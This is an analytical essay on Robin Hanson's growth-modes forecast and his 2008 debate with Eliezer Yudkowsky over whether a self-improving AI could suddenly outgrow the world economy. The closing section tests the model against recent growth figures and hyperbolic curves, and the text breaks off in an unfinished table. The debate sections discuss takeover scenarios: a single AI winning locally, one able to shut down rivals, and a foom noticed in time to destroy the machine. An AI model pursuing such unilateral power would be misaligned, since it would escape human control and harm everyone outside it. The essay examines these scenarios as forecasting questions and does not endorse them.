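# Robin Hanson's growth-modes model and its use in the debate over sudden AI takeoff

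## The 2000 paper: how the model is built and what it forecasts

Robin Hanson is an economist at George Mason University. Between 1998 and 2000 he wrote and revised a working paper, *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, which divides two million years of human economic history into a few eras, each with its own steady growth rate. Hanson calls these eras growth modes and names three, which are hunting, farming and industry. Each grew more than a hundred times faster than the one before. He argued that if the pattern holds once more, the world economy could within a century enter a mode in which output doubles every week or two.

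Hanson models the growth of world product, the value of all the goods and services the world produces in a year. He describes this growth by its doubling time, the time world product takes to double at the current rate. A doubling time of T years means yearly growth of 2^(1/T) − 1. A doubling time of 15 years, roughly that of the late twentieth century, therefore means growth of 4.7% a year, and Hanson's figure for farming, 909 years, means less than 0.1% a year. A doubling time of two weeks would mean 26 doublings a year, which multiplies output about 67 million times.

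The paper is relevant to the debate over "foom", the idea that an AI could improve itself from modest to overwhelming ability within days or weeks. It identifies the few times in history when growth jumped, and estimates how large and how sudden each jump was.

### The data

Economists have direct estimates of world product for only the last century or two. For earlier periods, Hanson used a series by the economic historian Brad De Long. Equitable Growth's *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.-Present* (2014), a reprint of De Long's 1998 text, describes how he multiplied the number of people alive at each date by a "largely-Malthusian" estimate of income per head. Malthusian here means that extra output went into supporting more people, which left everyone near subsistence. World product in the early periods is therefore roughly proportional to population, and Hanson accordingly measures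 output by the number of people it could support at a subsistence income.

De Long's values before 10,000 BC came from speculations one author published in 1960. Hanson replaced them with two newer estimates, about ten thousand people around 2 million BC and about half a million at 750,000 BC. The finished series in the May 2000 revision has 54 points, only two of which cover nearly all of the hunting era.

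The growth rate of the hunting phase is easy to check by hand. The population grew from ten thousand to about four million by the start of farming, a factor of 400, or 8.6 doublings. Over two million years, that is one doubling about every 230,000 years. The genetic evidence behind the oldest figure is consistent with steady growth over that period but does not establish it. Ege Erdil's essay *Phase transitions and AGI* points out that the hunting phase may have been a tenth as long as Hanson's date implies.

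The recent end of the series also has a weakness. De Long's preferred version, which Hanson used, adds a fourfold rise in output per head since 1800 to allow for kinds of goods that did not exist then. This adjustment accounts for two of the industrial era's doublings. De Long called its size somewhat arbitrary and also published a version without it, which AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* uses.

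### Two curves through the same points

Hanson first tried the simplest way of joining eras, adding exponential curves together. The faster-growing terms start small but eventually overtake the slower ones. He chose the sizes and doubling times that minimised the squared error in the logarithm of world product, so that missing by a factor of two counts equally in 5000 BC and in 1950. With four terms, the average error was 1.8%, compared with 10% for the best hyperbolic curve (one whose growth rate rises with the size of the economy). The four doubling times were 230,000, 860, 58 and 15 years.

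Three of these look like hunting, farming and industry. The 58-year term, which leads from 1730 to 1903, has no obvious counterpart in history. Hanson thought it appeared only because a plain sum turns too sharply from one era to the next to fit the slow change from farming to industry. Dropping the term made the fit visibly much worse.

So he replaced the sum with a formula that economists use for combining inputs, the constant-elasticity-of-substitution or CES combination:

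C(x, y, a) = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

Here x is the output of the old mode, y that of the new one, and the power a sets how sharp the transition is. With a = 1 the formula is the plain sum. With a very large it returns whichever of x and y is bigger, so growth switches at once from the old rate to the new. The case of a near 0 is easier to see from the growth rate of C, which is a weighted average of the two modes' rates, the new mode having the weight y^a / (x^a + y^a). As a approaches 0 that weight stays close to one half however large y becomes, and the transition never finishes. (Hanson's text describes this limit as the product of x and y, with the growth rates adding; strictly, they average.)

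Combining three modes this way brought the average error to 1.7%. The May 2000 values are doubling times of 224,000 years for hunting, 909 for farming and 6.3 for industry, with a power of 2.4 for the transition to farming and 0.094 for the transition to industry. Hanson interprets a power above 1 as substitution, since farmers and hunters competed for the same land and labour, and farming displaced hunting. A power below 1 means the modes complement each other, as when better farming freed workers for industry and farms adopted industrial techniques.

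The world economy has never doubled in as little as 6.3 years. On this fit, that is because the industrial term does not overtake the old one until 2020. When the programmer Hal Finney queried the figure, Hanson (2000) replied that growth in the middle of a transition runs at only half its final rate, so the model implied a doubling time of about 15 years for the late twentieth century. Consistent with this, calculating with Hanson's weights gives doubling times of about 62 years in 1800, 27 in 1900 and 15 in 1990.

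The same arithmetic gives a doubling time of 12.5 years by 2020, but the world economy has grown more slowly than that. According to the figures in Coefficient Giving's *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, which don't account for new kinds of goods, output took nineteen years to double, from 2000 to 2019. The 6.3-year doubling time is an extrapolation to the end of a transition, and growth so far this century gives it little support.

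### What starts a new mode

To explain why the economy did not switch to faster growth earlier, Hanson draws on existing models of the industrial revolution. The simplest of these assume that a new growth mode cannot work until the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology. In a looser variant, people discover new modes by chance, and a larger economy gives them more chances to do so. Either way, a transition should come roughly when world product reaches some threshold.

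On Hanson's account, a new growth mode starts as a small part of the economy, long before it noticeably affects total output. Many activities grow faster than the economy, but nearly all slow down as they become large relative to the rest. Very rarely, one keeps its pace and the whole economy speeds up to match. Farming populations grew exponentially for several thousand years before the date at which farming takes over in the model. Hanson's candidate for the early form of the industrial mode is organised science. The number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world product took around a century to double. He offers the match with the industrial mode's doubling time as weak evidence. It is weak because he looked for series with the right doubling time, and different measures of science give different results. Important discoveries doubled every 20 years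 and the number of American engineers every 10.

### How fast the next mode would be

The forecast assumes that the next speedup will resemble earlier ones. The doubling time fell from 224,000 years to 909 in the shift from hunting to farming, a factor of 246, and from 909 years to 6.3 in the shift from farming to industry, a factor of 144. Dividing 6.3 years (about 329 weeks) by 246 gives a new doubling time of 1.3 weeks, and dividing by 144 gives 2.3 weeks.

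Hanson adds a third comparison, from before any economy existed. The largest animal brains doubled in size about every 34 million years, and the hunting economy grew about 150 times faster. The same speedup from today's economy would give the next growth mode a doubling time of 2.1 weeks. He called the agreement among the three a "remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate".

The paper's other curve, put through the same steps, is much less precise.

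| Curve (May 2000) | Mode | Doubling time | Leads from | Speedup over previous mode | Next doubling time if that speedup recurs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of four | Hunting | 230,000 years | 2 million BC | about 150 | 0.1 years |
| | Farming | 860 years | 4700 BC | about 270 | 0.05 years |
| | Unnamed | 58 years | 1730 | about 15 | 1 year |
| | Industry | 15 years | 1903 | about 4 | 4 years |
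| CES of three | Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | about 150 | 2.1 weeks |
| | Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | 246 | 1.3 weeks |
| | Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | 144 | 2.3 weeks |

The estimates of 1.3 weeks and four years differ by a factor of about 160. Nearly all of that gap depends on whether the acceleration since 1730 is counted as one slow transition or two smaller ones. The data give little basis for choosing, since both curves have the same number of free parameters and the CES curve's total squared error is only 8.5% lower. Hanson preferred the CES version, and there is a fair case for that, because the 58-year mode doesn't correspond to anything in particular. But this preference is a historical judgement, and the precision of "two weeks" depends on it.

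Assuming a single industrial transition, the forecast for the next doubling time stays well under a year after either of two corrections. If industry's doubling time has already levelled off at 15 years and will never reach 6.3, the speedup from farming to industry was 61-fold. The next doubling time is then 3 weeks if the jump from hunting to farming recurs, or 13 weeks if the jump from farming to industry does. If instead hunting grew ten times faster than Hanson estimated, in line with Erdil's doubt about its length, the jump from hunting to farming shrinks to about 25-fold. A repeat of that jump again gives 13 weeks.

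Hanson revised his published forecast several times. His first announcement, *Long-Run Growth Trends* (June 1998), gave a doubling time between one month and four years, close to the range that the sum of exponentials gives. By March 2000, in *Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?*, the forecast was "weeks, not years". Hanson's abstract of December 2000 gave "days, not years". A popular essay of 2004, which Finney (2004) reposted to a mailing list, narrowed this to between seven and sixteen days.

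### When it would come

For timing, Hanson assumed that modes last for similar numbers of doublings, and he counted the doublings in two ways.

One rule forecasts the next transition from how far each mode raised world product above the level that the earlier modes alone would have reached. In the CES fit, hunting raised it by 8.9 doublings and farming by 7.6. Industry had already passed 9.2 by 2000, so the rule puts the next transition in 1996 if industry matches hunting, or 1976 if it matches farming, both in the past when Hanson wrote. The rule gives a future date, 2072, only if it uses the sixteen doublings of animal brain size instead. Industry could add more than nine doublings while still being the smaller term because the power is low. Two equal terms joined with a = 0.094 make a total about 1,600 times the size of either.

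The other rule counts only the doublings a mode itself completes while it leads. Farming leads from 4856 BC to 2020, which is 7.6 doublings of 909 years each. The same number of 6.3-year doublings takes 48 years and ends in 2067. Using the number of doublings for hunting instead gives an end date of 2075, and using the number for brains gives 2120. The sum of exponentials gives different dates under the first rule: 1963, 2032, 2066 and 2162.

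Hanson tested the curves by refitting them to the data up to 1900 and using them to predict growth over the following century. World product actually rose 37-fold. The sum of exponentials predicted a 35-fold rise, while the CES curve, which he preferred, predicted only a 22-fold rise, mainly because it put the crossover to industry at about 2060 instead of 2020. However, it estimated industry's final doubling time at 6.4 years, almost the same as the 6.3 from the full series. Hanson concluded that the timing estimates were less reliable than the growth rates.

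The test starts with industry well under way, though, so the curve only has to complete a transition that already appears in the data. Forecasting a mode that has not begun is harder. Someone in the farming era who knew Hanson's rule and his numbers would have divided farming's doubling time of 909 years by each of the two earlier speedups and expected a next doubling time of 3.7 or 6 years, reasonably close to the actual 6.3. Assuming that farming would last 8.9 doublings, as hunting did, the same person would have expected industry to take the lead around the year 3200. That is about twelve centuries too late, but it is little more than one farming doubling, so the rule does tolerably well when its errors are measured in doublings. A date such as 2067 could likewise be off by several industrial doublings without anything unusual having happened.

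Erdil made the uncertainty explicit by treating the number of doublings in a mode as a random draw from a distribution whose rate is unknown, then updating on the two completed modes and the ten or so doublings that industry has already lasted. Under Erdil's preferred distribution, the chance that the industrial mode ends within two more doublings is about 14%. Erdil also gives a cruder estimate, which he says errs on the early side. It assumes a constant chance of around 10% that the mode ends in each doubling, which gives a median of about seven more doublings. At twenty years per doubling, that is well over a century, later than most of Hanson's dates. Erdil notes that two completed modes are the minimum needed to estimate a spread.

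### How sudden it would be

In the model, how quickly the economy reaches a new doubling time depends on the power a as well as on the doubling time itself. Hanson assumed the next transition would be as gradual as the industrial one. In his example in the May 2000 text, a new mode with a doubling time of 2.3 weeks first becomes noticeable in 2041. By 2047 the economy would have grown by a larger factor than in the whole period from two million BC to 2040. The 2004 essay gives growth rates for a similar path: 6% in 2040, 8% in 2042, 14% in 2043, 50% in 2044, 150% in 2045 and 500% in 2046.

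These few years of warning come from choosing a power of 0.094. With that power and a doubling time of 2.3 weeks, the new mode's weight in the growth rate rises from 10% to 90% in about three years. With farming's power of 2.4, the same rise takes six weeks. Each kind of transition has happened once, and the paper gives no argument for expecting the smoother kind again.

### Hanson's hedges

Every version of the forecast holds only if faster growth modes are possible and the next transition resembles the earlier ones. Hanson acknowledged that the economy might instead be nearing fundamental limits on growth. In the April 2000 abstract, he called the result a "fantastic and radical prediction". In the May text, he wrote that the world economy "will likely see" a dramatic change within the next century. He softened this to "could see" in a later version, quoted in Cold Takes' *A note on historical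 economic growth*, and wrote in the December abstract only that the pattern "weakly suggests" such a change. Holden Karnofsky, who writes Cold Takes, sees no strong reason why growth modes should follow any pattern in their timing or speed, but accepts Hanson's extrapolation as a reasonable best guess if they do.

Hanson did not expect such growth to last. He thought the economy would reach physical limits within a few decades at most, and even a mode with a two-year doubling time would end after forty years if it ran for twenty doublings.

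He was also unsure what could drive it. In an earlier paper, *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (1998), he had judged it unlikely that any single new technology could quickly push the world into very fast growth, because economies take so long to absorb even something as widely useful as the computer. Finney, reposting the 2004 essay, asked how Hanson reconciled the two positions. The essay contains part of an answer. About 70% of world income pays for human labour, and the number of workers can grow only as fast as the population. Machines able to do almost everything people do, whether robots or computer emulations of human brains, would remove that limit, since factories could build as many as were needed. With such machines, simple growth models allow a doubling time of a month, a week or even less. That explains how the economy might grow so quickly once the machines are common,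 but Hanson does not work out in the essay how long adopting them would take, which was the obstacle in the 1998 paper.

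## The 2008 debate: growth modes against foom

In June 2008 Hanson restated the growth-modes argument for engineers in *Economics Of The Singularity*, an article in IEEE Spectrum. He used rounder figures than in the 2000 paper, including a 15-year doubling time for industry, and put the two past speedups at about 250-fold and 60-fold. He wrote that if the next speedup resembled them, the world economy would soon double in "somewhere from a week to a month".

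Starting from a 15-year doubling time, those speedups give about three weeks to three months. The published range requires the 6.3-year doubling time from the 2000 paper, which gives 1.3 to 5.5 weeks. But with a 6.3-year doubling time, the industrial speedup is 144-fold, not 60-fold, so the range mixes two versions of the model.

The essay also opens more confidently than Hanson intended. In the published version, he expects a break "more dramatic" than the farming and industrial revolutions. Hanson noted on his blog that his last draft had said only that a break "may" come, and that it would be just as dramatic as those two.

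### Why machine workers would speed growth

Hanson looked for an innovation that could affect the whole economy at once. Even radical nanotechnology would mostly make manufacturing cheaper, and manufacturing was under 10% of American output. Replacing human labour could have a much larger effect, because labour earns most of the world's income. He guessed that the best chance of doing this within a century was whole brain emulation, which means scanning a particular brain finely enough to build a computer model that behaves as that brain would. The first such model, or em, might cost billions of dollars, and the millionth copy a few thousand or less.

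Machines have taken over human jobs for centuries without any such jump in growth. Hanson's earlier paper *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* modelled why. A machine competes with people for the job it does, but it also makes the remaining human jobs more valuable, and so far the second effect has mostly been larger. Ems would be different because they would be about as good as people at most jobs, so a small fall in their cost could let them take over a very large share of the work.

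Growth would speed up for three reasons. First, as Hanson argued in his 2004 essay, factories could build workers as fast as they are needed. He now thought this alone could double or quadruple the growth rate. Second, the cost of computing falls faster than the economy grows, and the cost of workers would fall with it. Third, a faster-growing economy would use and develop more computers, and so improve them faster still.

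Only the first reason comes with a number, a quadrupling of the growth rate, which would cut a 15-year doubling time to a little under four years. The three reasons make much faster growth plausible, but the forecast of a doubling time of weeks comes from the historical pattern. Hanson also stressed that none of this requires machines to become smarter than people, but Yudkowsky thought an account without smarter-than-human machines left out the most important part.

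### The case against a single winner

In 2008, Hanson shared the blog *Overcoming Bias* with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who founded the nonprofit now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They argued about foom there in June and again in November and December. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts. Yudkowsky expected that an AI able to redesign itself would use each improvement to find the next, and that a single AI could outgrow the rest of the world this way. This would be a local takeoff, rather than one shared by many projects or the whole economy.

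Hanson argues against foom from past transitions in which the growth rate of a whole economy rose and stayed high. Dozens of influences on growth have come and gone over the last few million years, but he counts only three such jumps: the arrival of humans, farming and industry. An AI's ability to edit its own design is one more influence, so judging by this record, it probably won't cause a jump by itself.

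Hanson next argued that most improvements are small and come from the many people who build and use a thing. A tractor has thousands of parts, and a large improvement to one of them does little for the whole. The world economy has more parts than anything else people have made, so Hanson expected it to improve the most smoothly.

These small improvements also spread to others. In his June 2008 post *Outside View of Singularity*, Hanson argued that the pioneers of each transition gained a smaller advantage over everyone else than the pioneers of the previous one. Early humans gained a large advantage over other apes because the apes could not copy them, but people could copy farming and industry. Britain started the industrial revolution and gained little relative to the rest of Western Europe, though Western Europe gained a good deal over outsiders. An AI in a basement that took over the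 world would reverse this trend.

Hanson gave another reason for the trend, which may not apply to machines. He supposed that a pioneer's lead lasts for a fixed share of a doubling time, and doubling times have come to contain fewer generations. At 25 years a generation, farming took about 36 generations to double and industry takes less than one. But software can copy itself in minutes, so even a two-week doubling time could contain many generations. Hanson acknowledged that this part of the argument depends on generation times, and relied more on the spread of information and on economies becoming more dependent on each other.

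The growth data support only the first of these steps. World product is a total, so the series would look the same whether one machine or a billion workers produced the next jump. The claims about small innovations and leaks may well be right, but they rest on economists' research into innovation and on Hanson's reading of three very different transitions, one of them between species.

### UberTool, Engelbart and the race to build an em

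In one of the Hanson and Yudkowsky posts, Hanson compared foom to the business plan of UberTool, an imaginary company whose tools are each useful for improving the others. UberTool plans to keep the improvements to itself until its costs are low enough to enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what it would take to convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of working.

The nearest real case Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build better computer tools. By 1968 Engelbart's team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. It lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. The team had foreseen the right tools decades early, but the tools did not make it radically more productive, even at building tools. Hanson explained that good tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually come from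 a large community of users.

Yudkowsky thought the comparison failed because Engelbart's tools helped his team but left their brains as they were, whereas an AI could improve the mind that does the inventing. He thought the speed of that feedback explained why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart had not. The example does show that a team can have a large head start in self-improving tools and gain little from it, but it offers little evidence about a system that redesigns its own mind, since Engelbart had no such system.

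Hanson then considered a race to build the first em. He expected dozens of groups to enter once an attempt with a 1% chance of success cost less than a billion dollars. News of a working em would attract enormous investment, and because he could not imagine many ways to build one, he doubted that the leader could be much more than a year ahead. The leader would still have to cut costs through many small improvements. It would start selling ems as soon as they undercut the wages of some profession, even if that risked more leaks. The winner might become extremely rich, and its country might dominate the world as much as Britain once did.

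Carl Shulman, a guest contributor, objected that the leader could copy a few loyal experts millions of times, and that the copies would stay united better than any human cartel. He added that firms and armies often keep secrets for months. Hanson replied that companies would choose people to scan for their sanity and earning power, which would not make the copies especially loyal. He also argued that human projects leak far more information than humans ever leaked to chimpanzees.

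But a year's lead would matter much more in a fast-growing economy. If output doubles every month, a year is twelve doublings, or a factor of about 4,000. Hanson can rule out a single winner only if leads shrink along with doubling times, as he had supposed in June, or if the leader cannot grow that fast without the rest of the economy. He had arguments for both, but again they do not come from the growth series.

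### How fast, and how local

On 18 November Hanson summarized his and Yudkowsky's positions. They agreed that machine intelligence would more likely than not arrive within a century, and that long-term trends offer some evidence about the future, but not strong evidence. They disagreed most about the chance that a single hand-coded AI would go suddenly and without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put the chance below 1% and believed Yudkowsky put it above 10%.

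Hanson also thought change could be rapid. He had written in the IEEE Spectrum essay that if the next transition were as gradual as the industrial one, the world economy would be doubling every year within three years of the first visible departure from normal growth. It might grow a millionfold in the two years after that.

In December Hanson described Yudkowsky's scenario as growth of over twenty orders of magnitude, or some sixty doublings, in about a week. Yudkowsky did not accept the one-week timescale. He expected an AI to need some years to reach a critical point, then to improve by two to six orders of magnitude before it developed nanotechnology, and to grow further after that. He said his argument would hold just as well if the foom took two years.

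Sixty doublings in two years is one every twelve days, within the range of nine to sixteen days that Hanson's 2000 paper had forecast for the entire world economy. Hanson and Yudkowsky therefore disagreed little about speed, and Hanson wrote that "the real sticking point seems to be locality". Speed still affected how much warning others would have. Hanson noted that if people noticed a two-year foom after one year, they would have another year to destroy the machine. Yudkowsky thought that keeping a project secure for two years would be difficult but not unheard of.

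### Extrapolating across a change in causes

Yudkowsky's main reply was about Hanson's method. Hanson took what psychologists call the outside view, forecasting from the record of similar past cases rather than from the causes at work in the case at hand, which is the inside view. Experiments favour the outside view for everyday plans. People asked to describe exactly how they will do their Christmas shopping expect to finish much earlier than they actually do, and would predict better by recalling when they finished last year.

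Yudkowsky accepted this for cases that closely resemble each other, but expected it to fail when the underlying causes change. His example was Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. The engineers who produce those doublings think at the speed of human neurons. He argued that if they thought a million times faster, it would be very odd for chips to keep improving at the old rate. He could not say how much faster progress would be, only that it would speed up. He called this kind of loose reasoning from causes the weak inside view.

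He also found it strange that Hanson's forecast was the same whatever the next big innovation turned out to be. He thought a series of drugs that each added five IQ points might cut the economy's doubling time to about seven years, while a self-improving AI could easily cut it to less than a month. Hanson answered that his figure was an overall estimate, made without knowing which innovation would come next, and that different innovations could well produce different rates.

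Yudkowsky asked Hanson how surprised he would be if the series of exponentials failed to continue, and Hanson put the chance of that at between 1/4 and 1/2. The same day, he put the chance of a sudden single winner at under 1%. Even if a foom is impossible when the series continues, these figures imply that he gave it less than a 4% chance when the series fails. His confidence in that case can't come from the growth record, which is no longer a guide once the series has failed, so it must come from his views on innovation.

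Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, connected his objection to the Lucas critique in economics. Economists had observed that unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high. In the 1970s the Federal Reserve tried to lower unemployment by accepting more inflation, but employers and workers came to expect the inflation and the old relationship shifted. Robert Lucas concluded that predicting the effect of a new policy requires a model of things the policy does not change. Yudkowsky argued similarly that people with essentially the same brains produced all the technology in the record, so the growth curves might not hold once minds become faster, larger or better designed.

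Hanson's em economy adds more minds of the existing kind. Yudkowsky thought that faster or larger minds would matter more than extra ones, and better-designed minds most of all, so he expected Hanson's growth estimates to be much too low. In reply to a draft, Hanson said that leaving a factor out of a formal model does not mean considering it negligible. Yudkowsky agreed in general but thought that Hanson's omissions all pushed the estimate in the same direction.

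The objection is a good reason to distrust a forecast as exact as two weeks. Hanson's pattern has already held through one large change in how economies grow, from farming to industry, but human brains were much the same before and after. The objection is weaker on whether there would be a single winner, since faster and better-designed minds could speed up the whole economy as easily as they could speed up one project.

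### Which past events are similar

A forecast from similar cases depends on which cases the forecaster picks. Hanson picked jumps in the growth rate. Yudkowsky thought the closest precedents for a self-improving AI were the origin of life and the origin of human intelligence, because each introduced a new process for producing complex designs. One online commenter classed the whole idea with beliefs in the coming of a new world and said such beliefs had never come true. In a 2010 post, *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, Yudkowsky called this kind of argument "reference class tennis". With students' homework, he wrote, a forecaster has many past assignments, and the next one resembles them as closely as they resemble each other. Hanson had a few events that differed enormously, and Yudkowsky thought Hanson had discouraged people from weighing anything else.

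Hanson objected in the comments that he had spent months answering Yudkowsky's other arguments. He thought the question was which concepts to trust. He preferred those from growth economics, which thousands of researchers had tried out on real cases over decades, to Yudkowsky's concept of "optimization", which few people had used. In a later post in the Hanson and Yudkowsky collection, he called the past transitions a "useful, if weak" starting point and said that no hidden law required the next one to resemble them.

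So few cases can't support much more than that. The arrival of humans appears on both men's lists, and it is the clearest example of one group leaving all others behind. They disagreed about whether it is a precedent for AI or an exception that later transitions corrected.

### The wrong graph

Yudkowsky also objected to Hanson's plotting output against time. He wanted to compare the effort and skill put into improving things with the improvements that result. Natural selection produced ever more complex animals but seldom changed how selection itself works, and people have improved their technology without redesigning their brains. An AI that rewrites itself would directly improve the skill it uses to make further improvements.

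He illustrated this with chips that double in speed every 18 months while researchers think at a constant rate. If the researchers run on those chips, the next doubling takes 9 months, the one after that 4.5, and the speed becomes infinite after 36 months in total. In continuous form, let x be the time the researchers have experienced and e^x the speed of their chips, in suitable units. Then

dx/dt = e^x, so x = −ln(c − t),

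which becomes infinite when t reaches c. Yudkowsky did not believe the exact curve and expected physical limits to stop it. He thought the direction was right.

Hanson found this unpersuasive. He argued that anyone can make a model produce infinite growth by picking two things that speed each other up and leaving out everything else, including diminishing returns. Real economies contain many such loops, and together they usually produce steady exponential growth.

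Hanson also tried to test the idea against history. If changes to the process of improvement matter most, the largest jumps in growth should coincide with human culture, and the next largest with writing and science. The jumps he saw, at the arrival of humans, farming and industry, were of similar size. Writing appeared around the same time as farming, but few people could write and it did little for farmers. Scientific thinking had appeared in many places before the industrial revolution without much effect.

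Yudkowsky replied that Hanson was overinterpreting him. Hanson then asked why, if such changes had not caused the past speedups, anyone should expect one to cause the next. Returning to the subject in November, Yudkowsky wrote that it had not occurred to him to derive predictions about growth rates, and that output is a poor measure of how well something has been designed. For example, wolves that become better hunters but need more food may end up fewer in number. Hanson's question was fair. If Yudkowsky's theory makes no predictions about past growth, the growth record can't support it any more than it can refute it.

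### Whether one AI's improvements would spread

By 2013 Hanson and Yudkowsky largely agreed on why some leaders stay ahead and others do not. Yudkowsky observed that China was growing at about 8% a year and Australia at 3%, because China could easily import knowledge that others had produced. Chimpanzees could not import human genes, so they never caught up. The two still disagreed about whether competing AIs would be more like countries or more like species.

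In 2008 Yudkowsky argued that AI designs were so varied that one system could make little use of what another had learned. Hanson replied that new technologies usually begin in many incompatible styles and then settle on common standards. He also thought that an AI's ability would come mainly from its accumulated knowledge and much less from its architecture, or basic design. Twenty brilliant design insights that each doubled a system's effectiveness would make it a million times better, far short of sixty doublings.

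They debated in person in 2011, on the motion that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of their world than the first movers in the farming and industrial revolutions had. The audience voted 45 to 40 for the motion before the debate and 33 to 32 against it afterward. Yudkowsky pointed to the gap between humans and chimpanzees as evidence that a better brain design can make an enormous difference. Hanson attributed the gap to culture, which brings little benefit until a species can pass on enough of what it learns. Hanson gave the vote little weight because he thought contrarians usually win such debates.

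Yudkowsky still expected a local takeoff in 2013, mainly because he thought the returns to self-improvement would be very large. A rival only seven days behind might then face an AI that could already shut it down. But he had come to think a shared takeoff was "not completely unthinkable", both because of Hanson's argument about standards and because computer chess programs had improved faster once their developers began sharing code. This prospect did not reassure him, because the AIs could trade improvements with each other but human brains could not adopt them.

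## Testing the model against growth data and rival curves

Hanson's CES fit puts the midpoint of the industrial transition at 2020, so recent growth is a direct test of the fit. At the midpoint, the economy grows at the average of the two modes' rates. Their doubling times of 909 and 6.3 years correspond to continuous growth rates of 0.08% (ln 2/909) and 11.0% (ln 2/6.3) a year. The average is 5.5%, which compounds to 5.7% annually. With the fit's CES power of 0.094, growth should rise slowly to 5.9% by 2026 and eventually reach 11.6%.

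Actual growth has been much slower than the CES curve implies. The IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (April 2026) gives world growth of −2.7% in 2020, 6.7% in 2021, 3.8% in 2022, 3.3% in 2023, and 3.4% in both 2024 and 2025. It projects 3.1% for 2026, as does the October forecast reported in ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026). By these figures, the world economy grows 23% from 2019 to 2026, while the CES curve rises 48%. The pandemic explains little of the gap, since growth has averaged only 3.4% from 2022 on, a rate the CES curve passed in about 1937.

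Part of the gap comes from measurement, because De Long's series allows for new kinds of goods and the IMF's does not. Spread evenly over two centuries, that allowance adds about 0.7 percentage points a year, which would bring recent growth to 4.1%. The midpoint is also uncertain, since Hanson's fit to data up to 1900 put it at about 2060. But a midpoint of 2060, with the other values unchanged, still gives growth of 4.7% in 2026.

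The miss is strong evidence against the 6.3-year doubling time, and therefore against a forecast as exact as two weeks, but weaker evidence against growth modes in general. Hanson's other curve, the sum of four exponentials, has a 15-year doubling time for industry and gives growth of 4.7% a year today, which is too high but much closer. If industry has instead settled at the present doubling time of about 21 years, a speedup like the past ones would make the next mode's doubling time between 4 and 25 weeks.

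Slow growth today is also weak evidence about whether a new mode is coming, because in Hanson's model a new mode hardly affects total output until a few years before it takes over. This makes the model hard to test. Hanson's blog post *Testing My Growth Model* repeated the forecast of a new mode "within a century or so", and one reader replied that most people would be dead before they could check it.

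### Hyperbolic growth

The main rival to separate modes is a single curve whose growth rate rises with the size of the economy. If y is output, then

dy/dt = s·y^(1+B)

and the growth rate is s·y^B. With B = 0 this is ordinary exponential growth. With B above zero, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time. The solution is

y = [sB(t_c − t)]^(−1/B),

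which becomes infinite at the date t_c.

The usual explanation is a loop in which more people have more ideas, the ideas raise output, and the output supports more people. Ideas matter most because any number of people can use one at once. The economist David Roodman gives a simple example in the Coefficient Giving essay. An economy starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, produces one unit of output, and invests enough to double all four inputs. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to four. If investment also quadruples, it adds four units to each input in the next generation, so each grows from two units to six and output rises to 36.

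In 1960 the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbola to two thousand years of world population. The curve reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. They evidently chose the exact day as a joke, but the curve described the past well. It began to fail within a decade. Population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since halved, because people in richer countries have fewer children, so more output no longer produces more people.

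Economic growth could accelerate if richer societies spend more on research. In the data that AI Impacts examined, the growth rate historically rose by a factor of about 1.4 to 1.7 each time the economy doubled. Extrapolating the trend from 1300 to 1950 gives infinite output in the late twentieth century, and Hanson's best-fitting hyperbola reached infinity in 2004. Instead, growth stopped accelerating and has slowed somewhat over the last fifty years.

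### Was Hanson's comparison fair?

That hyperbola missed the data by 10% on average, while both of Hanson's exponential curves missed by less than 2%. But the exponential curves have more parameters, which makes a close fit easier. The sum of four exponentials has eight, a size and a doubling time for each term, and the CES curve also has eight, while a hyperbola has at most three.

With 54 data points, the usual statistical penalties for five extra parameters are far too small to close such a wide gap. But those penalties assume that errors at neighbouring points are independent, and Hanson noted that most of the remaining error comes in waves lasting 500 to 1,500 years. The 54 points therefore hold much less information than 54 independent measurements would.

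Fitting a curve to calendar dates also puts a hyperbola at a disadvantage. A plague that sets growth back by a century delays everything after it, so that one delay produces an error at every later date, and the errors become very large as the curve steepens. A fairer test would be to forecast each data point from the one before it.

Roodman (2020) built a model that does this in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*. He wrote the paper at Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, and posted it to a preprint server in May 2026. In his model, the growth rate is roughly s·y^B + δ + ε, where δ is a constant drift, such as depreciation, and ε is a new random shock at every moment. The shocks affect later growth, so an early invention can make all later growth come sooner. The model uses mathematics from asset pricing to give a probability distribution for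 output at any later date.

Roodman fitted the model to output from 10,000 BCE to 2019 and estimated B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. On that estimate, each doubling takes about two-thirds as long as the last. Most of the actual data lie between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulated histories, but those histories vary enormously in timing. In a sample of twenty, output reached infinity by 3000 BCE in one history and had not done so by 5000 CE in others.

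When the model starts from actual output in 2019, the median date for infinite output is 2047, with a 95% confidence range of 16 years either side. The chance that output never becomes infinite is about 1 in 10^69. This near-certainty about an impossible event comes from the form of the equation, because once B is clearly above zero and nothing in the model limits growth, output becomes infinite on almost every path.

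Roodman also refitted the model to the data before each date and compared its forecast with actual output. Output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the forecasts, and output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th. The four observations since 1990 were all unusually low relative to the forecasts. He concluded that nineteenth-century growth broke with the past and that recent growth has been slower and steadier than the model implies. A separate industrial mode would produce roughly this pattern of a burst followed by steady growth, so the forecast errors favour Hanson's model.

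The hyperbola also fits recent growth worst. Its growth rate is 1/[B(t_c − t)]. The figures in the table use this formula with Roodman's values of B and t_c and leave out the shocks.

| Curve | Growth in 2019 | Growth in 2026 |
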